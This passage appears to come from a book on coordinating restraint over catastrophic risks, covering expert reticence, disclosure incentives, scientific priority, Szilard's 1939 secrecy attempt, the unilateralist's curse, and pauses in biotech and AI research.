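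Temporary trouble, such as an economic collapse, could also explain the pattern, since it may both make a country back down and attract new challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military capabilities and for how often each country got into disputes, and the pattern also held when they compared the same pair of countries at different times. But they could not measure every weakness that a rival might notice.

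The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A sceptic who replied to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, accepted that America's record probably influences its potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another.

The finding about territory matters most for talks on catastrophic risk. It suggests that a government that gives way over AI has more to fear in later talks about AI than in a dispute over trade or borders. However, the disputes studied all involved military threats. A government that slows down because its rival has promised to do the same is not yielding to a threat, and it can make this clearer by insisting that both announce the slowdown together.

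### Why experts understate danger

Scientists usually need a reputation for sound judgement more than one for resolve, and a well-founded warning can damage it. Suppose a scientist warns of a disaster that she believes has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if her estimate is perfect, she has an 80 per cent chance of looking wrong. If she loses 1 unit of standing when she looks wrong and gains 2 when she looks right, her expected change in standing is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Yet the public may want the warning very much, since a disaster that would cost $100 billion has an expected cost of $20 billion at those odds.

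The climate scientist James Hansen describes this problem in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). He recalls a court case in which he said that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer for the car industry asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed with him. Hansen could not think of one on the spot, although many had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by email.

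Hansen blamed what he called the John Mercer effect, after a glaciologist who warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate. Scientists who called the warning alarmist seemed to gain authority from doing so, and Hansen believed that cautious researchers found it easier to get funding. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and specifically criticised the paper.

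His best evidence resembles the secret-ballot test. After he told Congress in the late 1980s that human activity was already warming the world, a journalist reported that colleagues at a scientific meeting seemed to disagree with him. Yet participants said that in a secret ballot "most people would say the greenhouse warming is probably there". They were bothered that he was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves.

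#### Least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists are warier of forecasts that turn out too high than of those that turn out too low, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Fear of being wrong should make scientists equally wary of both. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006.

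In its next report, in 2007, the panel projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because existing models could not simulate it reliably. The panel disclosed this omission, but many readers took the figures as a complete forecast. Some scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

Scientists had also seen others criticized for giving a dramatic warning. In February 1992, NASA researchers found chemical conditions in the Arctic that could destroy a great deal of ozone and warned that a hole might open that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said that the agency would wait for "a complete story" before issuing another press release. Jonathan Shanklin, one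 of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in 2009 that scientists' best guesses about future climate change were often more severe than those in the IPCC's reports.

Brysse and colleagues argue that political attacks cannot fully explain scientists' caution, because geologists showed similar caution where no industry had anything to lose. In the 1980s some geologists resisted the theory that a giant meteorite had helped to kill the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. Scientists value restraint, and they depend on colleagues' respect for jobs and grants.

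Planetary scientists who wanted a search for dangerous asteroids faced open ridicule, which they called the giggle factor. The ridicule weakened after July 1994, when astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks about as wide as the Earth. The collisions changed the estimated danger to Earth very little, but politicians could now discuss the subject without embarrassment. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years.

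#### How strong is the evidence?

Other climate scientists doubt that their colleagues hold back. Gavin (2019), in the RealClimate blog post *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence for least drama "weak tea". He pointed out that plenty of scientists had made dramatic predictions, including some of imminent Arctic sea-ice loss that had little physical basis. He argued that critics who rejected those predictions were correcting poor work, not avoiding drama. He also noted that the theory is hard to disprove, because reticent scientists would not admit that they hold back.

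A reader signing as Stefan replied that such predictions were exceptions, and that scientists who made them risked ridicule, public attacks and a loss of credibility. He added that a report written by consensus tends towards what most of its contributors can accept. This second argument may be stronger, since it holds even if no individual author is afraid.

The record since then is mixed. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) examined 17 old projections of global temperature and found 14 consistent with observations after allowing for actual emissions. This suggests little general bias in temperature projections. Hansen's illustration of the danger has not come true so far either. He supposed that the ice sheets would raise sea level by a centimetre in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every ten years, reaching about five metres by the end of the century. Inès Otosaka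 and colleagues (2023) used satellite data to estimate that the ice sheets added about a millimetre a year between 2016 and 2020, close to Hansen's starting rate.

Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argue that reticence affects accuracy as well as style. If a scientist states a risk as lower than she believes it to be, her forecast is less accurate, however responsible it sounds. One remedy is to report the likely range and the worst plausible case separately. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for sea-level rise but added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. Authors can accept such a statement without presenting two metres as their best guess.

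### Criticism and funding in existential-risk research

Researchers who study catastrophe can fear for their reputations. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm. They objected especially to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they said mixes moral assumptions about the future with the analysis of risks.

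In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer described what happened before she and Kemp published their paper. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and whose donors fund much of the research on existential risk. She wrote that she and Kemp had consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of them likely sceptics, and had reached version 28. Some reviewers helped generously, but others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that criticism of central figures would cost people their funding. Cremer and Kemp lost friends and collaborators, and several people thanked them in private but did not want their names connected with the argument.

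Funders and grant advisers denied that they would retaliate. The philosopher Will MacAskill said he was sorry about the pressure and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. A commenter replied that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", the largest funder. The head of another fund also invited critical work.

A commenter called Rubi blamed the hostile reception on the paper's quality. Rubi thought it covered too much and did not address obvious counterarguments, for example to its doubts about slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp's side replied that the paper set out open questions, and that critics demanded it answer counterarguments but did not demand this of better-established work. Several readers found the dispute hard to settle, because funders ought to reject poor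 research but can easily mistake research they disagree with for poor research.

Cremer wrote that she did not know whether the fear about funding was justified. The funders' assurances are some evidence that it was exaggerated, though they were easy to give, and biased funders might sincerely believe that they were judging quality. But reviewers who expected retaliation would have discouraged criticism even if no funder had intended to retaliate. Having several independent funders would help whether or not the fear was justified, because a researcher who offended one could apply to another.

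### Believing oneself alone

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most others do not. Suppose that 60 of Corvo's 100 researchers favour a pause, but each will say so only if she thinks at least half of the staff agree. If they all guess that only 30 agree, nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. A secret ballot would show that 60 favour a pause, and could end the silence in a day without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

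Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) looked for such a gap in a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether respondents would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give, but respondents estimated on average that only 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would. People underestimated one another in all 125 countries, although the difference was not statistically significant in one.

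Respondents who thought more people were willing to give were also more likely to be willing themselves. Each additional percentage point in their estimate was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing. If that link were entirely causal, correcting the whole 26-point underestimate would raise willingness by about 12 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who are willing to give may assume that others are like them.

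Another explanation may be that the pessimists were predicting what their neighbours would really pay, since agreeing to a donation in a survey costs nothing. Andre and colleagues partly answered this objection with an American sample, in which people who said yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than the rest when they had real money to divide. The survey answers are therefore related to actual giving, but this does not show that 69 per cent would keep paying every month.

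AI researchers also misjudge one another's views. Julian Michael and colleagues (2022) surveyed 480 researchers who work on language. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents expected 47 per cent to agree. A researcher with doubts about scaling could easily have underestimated how many colleagues shared them.

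It is harder to measure whether AI researchers will voice concern about danger, because surveys have more often asked how dangerous they think AI is than whether they would say so in public. Some indication comes from a June 2024 letter in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six signed anonymously, including every signatory who still worked at OpenAI. By July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories were willing to sign the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by name. Such signatures make it easier for colleagues to speak, because they show that the view is respectable.

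### What disclosure costs

A party that reports bad news promptly may suffer damage to its reputation that others avoid by hiding the news. The influenza pandemic of 1918 became known as Spanish flu, although nobody has shown that it began in Spain. It got the name partly because newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely while the countries at war censored theirs.

Reporting an outbreak can be expensive for a government. Suppose a government detects a new disease. If it reports the disease at once, foreign restrictions on trade and travel will cost it $500 million, and the disease will do $100 million of damage at home. If it waits, there is a 70 per cent chance that the outbreak will end unnoticed at almost no cost, and a 30 per cent chance that it will spread and cost $1.5 billion in all. Waiting costs about $450 million on average and reporting costs $600 million, so a government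 that ignored the danger to other countries would wait. If foreign governments eased their restrictions enough to halve the cost of them, reporting would cost $350 million and would be the better choice.

Catherine Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, analysed how quickly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. She found that governments reported late partly because they could not detect outbreaks and partly because they did not want to announce them. Better laboratories would therefore not be enough to end the delays if countries still expected to lose trade and tourists by reporting.

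South Africa had good laboratories and reported quickly. On 24 November 2021 it told WHO about a new variant of the coronavirus, which WHO named Omicron two days later. Britain, the European Union and the United States soon restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government said this was like "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists then found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before the South African report. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

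Governments can defend a short travel ban if it buys time to prepare, and none of them could know in the first days how dangerous the variant was. But the government of the next country to find a new variant would remember what happened to South Africa. Under international health rules in force since 2007, countries must notify WHO of a potential emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and other countries are asked to avoid unnecessary restrictions. Neither rule is backed by a fine. The Pandemic Agreement could offer countries more in return for sharing samples if its unfinished annex gave them a reliable claim to vaccines, but vaccines that arrived months later would not make up for a lost tourist season.

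AI companies face similar incentives when something goes wrong. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from discussions about the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public, which learned of the breach from the *New York Times* in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the executives decided against disclosure because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners and appeared to be a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

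A company's delay in disclosing an incident does not by itself show its motive. The company may fear embarrassment, but it may also need time to find out what happened, or to repair a weakness before other attackers learn of it. Its lawyers may have advised silence, or its managers may have thought the incident minor. Internal messages would help to distinguish these explanations, as would knowing whom the company told and when. If it promptly warned regulators and the organisations at risk in confidence but waited to tell the press, concern for security is a more plausible motive than if it told nobody.

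Confidential reporting, which aviation in the United States already uses, is a partial remedy. Pilots and other aviation staff can report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally will not penalise an unintentional violation that they report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AI laboratories could use a similar arrangement for near misses, with stricter rules for incidents that harm outsiders. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would also work better if each government promised not to publicise the other's reports.

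### Warnings that benefit the person giving them

When a company warns that its own product is dangerous, people may suspect it of advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because people might misuse it. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt, since it suggested that the program was remarkably powerful. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but this did not settle whether the original warning was sincere or meant as advertising.

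An AI company that asks for regulation may also want rules that suit it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays served both Baptists, who objected to the sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers, whose legal competitors had to stop selling. AI executives who ask for regulation can look like either group, and critics already suspect them of protecting their lead. Sam Altman called for licences for powerful models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. A company can consistently favour one rule and think another badly designed, but the report made his appeal less convincing.

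A warning is weak evidence of a firm's sincerity when self-interested firms would give one too. Suppose an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested, and expects 90 per cent of sincere firms and 60 per cent of self-interested ones to warn of danger. A warning raises the probability that the firm is sincere from 50 to only 60 per cent. If the observer expects 60 per cent of sincere firms but only 10 per cent of self-interested ones to postpone a finished and profitable product, a postponement raises that probability from 50 to about 86 per cent.

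A sacrifice is a convincing signal only if observers can see it. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 may have been expensive, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start. A more convincing signal would be a rule that burdened the company more than its rivals, or a contract that let outside evaluators publish results without its permission. A firm could also deposit money with an independent body, which it would forfeit if it broke a safety promise.

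Individuals sometimes send stronger signals than companies can. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take vested shares away from former employees. Because he expected to lose the shares when he refused, his decision still shows that he was sincere, though he could be wrong about the danger.

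A firm that hopes to profit from a warning may still be right about the danger, just as a company that sells smoke alarms may be right about fires. Regulators who doubt a firm's motives can ask people with nothing to gain whether its claim is true, or adopt the precaution in a form that gives the firm no advantage.

### When reputation supports cooperation

Reputation can also make parties do more than narrow self-interest would suggest. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that states seek out countries that honour their alliances and offer them better terms than they offer countries that break their word. A government that expects to need allies therefore has a reason to keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

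Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck (2002) produced a similar effect in the laboratory. Their players alternated between choosing whether to pay into a common fund and choosing whether to give money to another player after seeing how that player had behaved. Players who had not paid into the fund received less help, and contributions stayed high. Once players expected no more rounds of helping, contributions quickly fell to almost nothing.

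The review process barely raised contributions in the chip game based on the Paris Agreement, perhaps because players could only disapprove of a free rider. Milinski's players, by contrast, could withhold something the free rider wanted. AI companies' safety promises would be more credible if outside evaluators published which firms had kept theirs, and if insurers and large customers refused to deal with the firms that had not.

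## Scientific priority and action by a single researcher

Scientists want to be known for their discoveries as well as their sound judgement, and their colleagues give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. This credit is called priority. A researcher who holds back a dangerous result may lose priority to someone less careful. Holding it back may also achieve nothing. If 20 laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, any one of them can make the method public, even if the other 19 withhold it.

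If a journal recorded the date of a result and promised to recognise it, a researcher who cared only about credit could wait to publish without fear of losing priority. This promise would not stop a researcher who publishes because she believes, against everyone else's judgement, that the result is safe. To stop her, the others need a joint decision that she accepts or a rule that binds her.

### What coming second costs

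Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how losing priority affects biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit each finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it hidden until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either had published. The teams that came second received 21 per cent fewer citations (references in later papers), but got 44 per cent of the two papers' total. The 822 scientists in the field whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected the second team to fare much worse.

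| | Scientists' estimate | Database record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after one has submitted a paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if that happens | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of being beaten by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16 per cent of citations using the scientists' estimates, and 0.6 per cent using recorded outcomes. Better information might therefore make some researchers more willing to wait. But a team that delayed for a year to allow a safety review would run a much higher risk of being beaten than 3 per cent, and a discovery that founds a new field may bring the winner a larger share of the credit than a protein structure does. Being beaten also hurts beginners more, with their later work receiving 34 per cent fewer citations, against 16 per cent fewer for experienced scientists.

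Fear of coming second also makes researchers less careful. Teams in the most competitive races to determine protein structures deposited their results two months sooner than others and did significantly worse work, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

### Szilard's proposal of 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart 1976) reports that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

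In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, which he called remote. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* their colleague Isidor Rabi replying that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

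On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French team in Paris. He explained the danger and said he would send a cable if physicists in America agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

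Szilard's and Fermi's groups had just found the same thing and had sent papers to the *Physical Review*, but had asked the editor to delay them. Fermi disliked the delay but had agreed to go along with the majority. Once the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He thought the Americans could still persuade Joliot-Curie to join them by withholding their own results, since they would know his results but he would not know theirs.

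On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French team with a proposal:

1. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would record who had found what and when.
2. The journals would not print the papers until it was clear that they would do no harm.
3. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible but went along, and so did a laboratory in Washington that had also been studying neutrons from uranium. The organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

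The French team replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had reported the Washington laboratory's work in February. Szilard answered that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, and repeated his request. Joliot-Curie cabled that he favoured publishing now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

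The Americans then published too. Szilard later learned that the head of Columbia's physics department had decided to publish partly because he believed the results had already leaked to Illinois. In fact, the physicist there who knew of them had promised Szilard to keep them secret.

### How far priority explains the refusal

According to Weart, the French physicists later recalled several reasons for refusing. They feared that others would publish and eclipse them, making it hard to raise money for research on nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. The team also thought that a bomb was many years away and that private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

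Joliot-Curie explained himself to Szilard in a letter on 19 April. He wrote that other laboratories were working on the question and that the press had already explained how much energy fission might release. He accepted the principle of an agreement but said it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work. He did not mention credit, but this is weak evidence that priority was unimportant, because few scientists would admit to a rival that they were afraid of being beaten.

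Szilard's proposal protected credit by recording the date of each paper. That should have satisfied the French if they had cared only about priority and had trusted the others. But a date in an editor's files would not have helped them win money from officials who had never heard of the result. They had also probably just seen an American press release that wrongly described their March discovery as confirming the Washington laboratory's work, which would have given them little reason to trust others to respect their claims.

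Like the French, Fermi valued open publication, doubted that a bomb was near and stood to lose credit, yet he was willing to wait as long as the majority wished. He could argue with the people behind the plan and see that they were serious, whereas the French had one letter and a few cables. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. The French were unwilling to wait while others published because they wanted priority, but their doubt that others would wait seems to have contributed at least as much to their refusal.

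### Secrecy in the United States

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a few others to hold back theirs. Columbia also kept secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could be used in a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

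In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, a material for bombs, without noticing what it could lead to. Other scientists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would clear harmless papers for publication and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, without any government involvement, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

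Protecting credit cannot explain why Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed, because both offered to record the dates of withheld papers. By the time Breit made his proposal, the war had made the danger obvious. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also needed only the consent of American editors, whom authors could not easily bypass. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, which fits Hill and Stein's finding that losing priority hurts beginners most.

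Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to judge, since the German programme had other weaknesses. The secrecy also gave one side in a war an advantage and was never meant to stop everyone from getting the bomb. Secrecy of that kind is easier to agree on than restraint by all sides.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even researchers with no interest in credit can undo one another's restraint. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a situation with these features:

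- Each of several people or groups can carry out some initiative alone, and the others cannot stop it.
- All of them care only about the common good, and each will act if it thinks the initiative would do more good than harm.
- The initiative has the same value whoever carries it out.
- Each group's estimate of that value contains a random error, independent of the others' errors and as likely to be too low as too high.

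When any one of several groups can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If an initiative is harmful and each of *N* groups independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose 20 groups could release the design of a dangerous virus, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging this safe. The chance that none makes the mistake is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, so the chance of a release is 64 per cent. With five groups it would be 23 per cent, and with 50 groups 92 per cent.

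Competition for priority makes the curse worse, because a group that wants credit has a reason to persuade itself that publishing is safe. If this raised each group's chance of publishing from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would publish would rise from 64 to 88 per cent.

The events of 1939 fit this account only partly. Joliot-Curie's laboratory alone could undo the restraint of all the others, but Joliot-Curie was not unusually optimistic. Fermi and Bohr also thought a bomb unlikely, so if physicists had voted on the danger, Szilard might well have lost.

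#### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias towards acting. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest three ways of following it.

The groups can share their evidence and discuss it, although this is risky when the evidence is the dangerous information. A group that cannot consult the others can ask what it would believe if it knew that all of them had decided against acting. In one of the paper's examples, both the initiative's true value and the error in judging it are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each group should then act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54 when there are two groups, or more than 1 when there are four. Finally, the groups can "comply in action, defy in thought", in the paper's words,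 by deferring to a vote, a law or an established custom while keeping their own opinions, as Fermi did in March 1939.

Even a weak rule requiring agreement can greatly reduce the chance of a release. If a group in the 20-group example could release the design only when at least one other group also thought it safe, that chance would fall from 64 to 26 per cent. If a majority had to agree, it would be less than one in a billion.

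#### Objections

These figures depend on the groups making independent mistakes. Scientists read the same journals and often learned from the same teachers, so they may make the same mistakes. If all 20 groups relied on one faulty safety study that had a 5 per cent chance of misleading them, the chance of a release would be 5 per cent. This would remove both the curse and the benefit of voting, because a majority would be misled as often as a single group. Outside reviewers who use different methods would help more than another vote among colleagues.

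Conformity can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. Suppose that publishing a warning would do good, but a shared habit of deference gives each of 20 insiders only a 30 per cent chance of recognising this. Someone will almost certainly publish the warning if any insider may do so alone, but the chance of publication falls to about 2 per cent if a majority must agree.

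Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors who were right more readily than those who were wrong, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. They add that a vote could include outsiders affected by the decision, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. They accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when scholars deferred too much to authority. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may need the principle more than their predecessors did.

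This reply works better for dangerous designs than for warnings. A government can correct a false warning, though not without some harm, but nobody can withdraw published instructions for making a virus. Researchers could therefore require agreement before anyone releases a dangerous method, but leave everyone free to report that a danger exists.

The principle does not require that the most cautious person decide for everyone, though this is another worry about it. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same problem in reverse. If each of 20 groups could block a useful vaccine trial and had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one blocked it. A majority vote avoids both problems, provided that the groups can identify one another and will accept the result.

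### Later attempts at restraint

Biologists have tried several times to hold back their own research, with different degrees of outside enforcement.

| Attempt | What researchers gave up | Who could enforce it | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments for about seven months | Nobody at first; public funders from 1976 | Yes |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | Experiments on how the virus spreads, for a year | Nobody formally, though funders had influence | Yes, but it began after the key experiments |
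| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous, since 2014 | Public money for some projects | The US government, for work it funds | Rules have changed repeatedly and leave gaps |
| Mirror bacteria, since December 2024 | Future attempts to create them | Funders, by refusing money | So far, though nobody can yet make them |

#### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. As Bostrom and colleagues note, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where researchers agreed on guidelines for resuming work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made these guidelines a condition of its grants.

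Several of those who signed the request were leaders in the field, so they were accepting the same delay they asked of others. Because everyone stopped together and expected to restart soon, nobody fell far behind. The experiments later proved less dangerous than many had feared, and the government relaxed its rules. The pause was still reasonable, because the scientists did not know this in 1974 and lost only a few months.

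#### H5N1 and later rules on pathogens

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin modified H5N1, the bird flu whose samples Indonesia had withheld, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. That December a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details, fearing that someone might copy the work. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year.

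The pause held, but it was a weak test of whether researchers would give up priority. Both teams had already finished their main experiments and sent their papers to journals, so they had little credit to lose by stopping. The pause also did not keep the methods secret. The advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012. Supporters of publication argued that the findings would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

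Governments then became more involved. The United States stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014, and replaced the halt with case-by-case reviews in 2017. It combined its rules in a new policy in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy and, in the meantime, to suspend federal funding for the most dangerous of this research.

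A funder can enforce such rules without detecting every experiment, because a laboratory that loses its grants often cannot continue. But these American rules have mainly covered government-funded work. A privately funded laboratory, or one in another country, could carry on and win the priority that American researchers had given up.

#### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth consistently uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, so it could infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Science*. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the ability to make such an organism was probably at least a decade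 away. The scientists estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health.

Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life but gave it up. They do not believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The early warning makes restraint easier, because few careers depend on the work yet and no team is close to finishing first. Researchers can also try to agree before any group is able to act alone. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the authors, told AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

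Useful research makes this agreement harder to define. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones and might make good drugs. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Neither project would create a mirror bacterium, but together they could supply most of what someone would need to make one. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Researchers give up little by promising not to make the bacterium itself, but some would lose papers, grants and possible medicines if these earlier steps were limited.

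So far, funders and advisory bodies have acted before legislators. ECOticias reports that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that scientists and funders first adopt a code of conduct, which could help prepare for regulation of the technologies involved. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise American policymakers to work on slower measures, such as laws and treaties, alongside quicker ones.

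Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, when Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote about it in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. Researchers' restraint has therefore held, but it has not yet been severely tested. If 20 groups became able to make mirror bacteria, a shared norm against making them would work only if every group followed it. A vote limited to those groups would also exclude scientists who had abandoned the work because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues warn that excluding such people could bias a decision towards going ahead.

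### The AI pause letter

The open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause resembled the biologists' appeals but had much less effect. It called for a public and verifiable pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

Most people who signed the 2023 letter were not training the kind of AI systems it concerned, so they gave up nothing by signing. Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments in 1974, but a professor who signed the 2023 letter could not stop OpenAI's. Similarly, the laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 statement could not commit their companies. The 2023 letter also did not bind signers who were able to act. Elon Musk signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and released its first model in November.

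Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He had not promised to observe the six-month pause requested in an open letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail, so OpenAI could have started training the next day without breaking a commitment. An outsider might still have mistaken his statement for compliance with the letter.

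## What comparisons across treaties and risks show

Different obstacles often leave similar records, so historians can misread why an agreement failed as easily as outsiders could have misread Altman's statement. Comparing many agreements can help distinguish the obstacles, but only if the comparison avoids some common errors.

### How comparisons mislead

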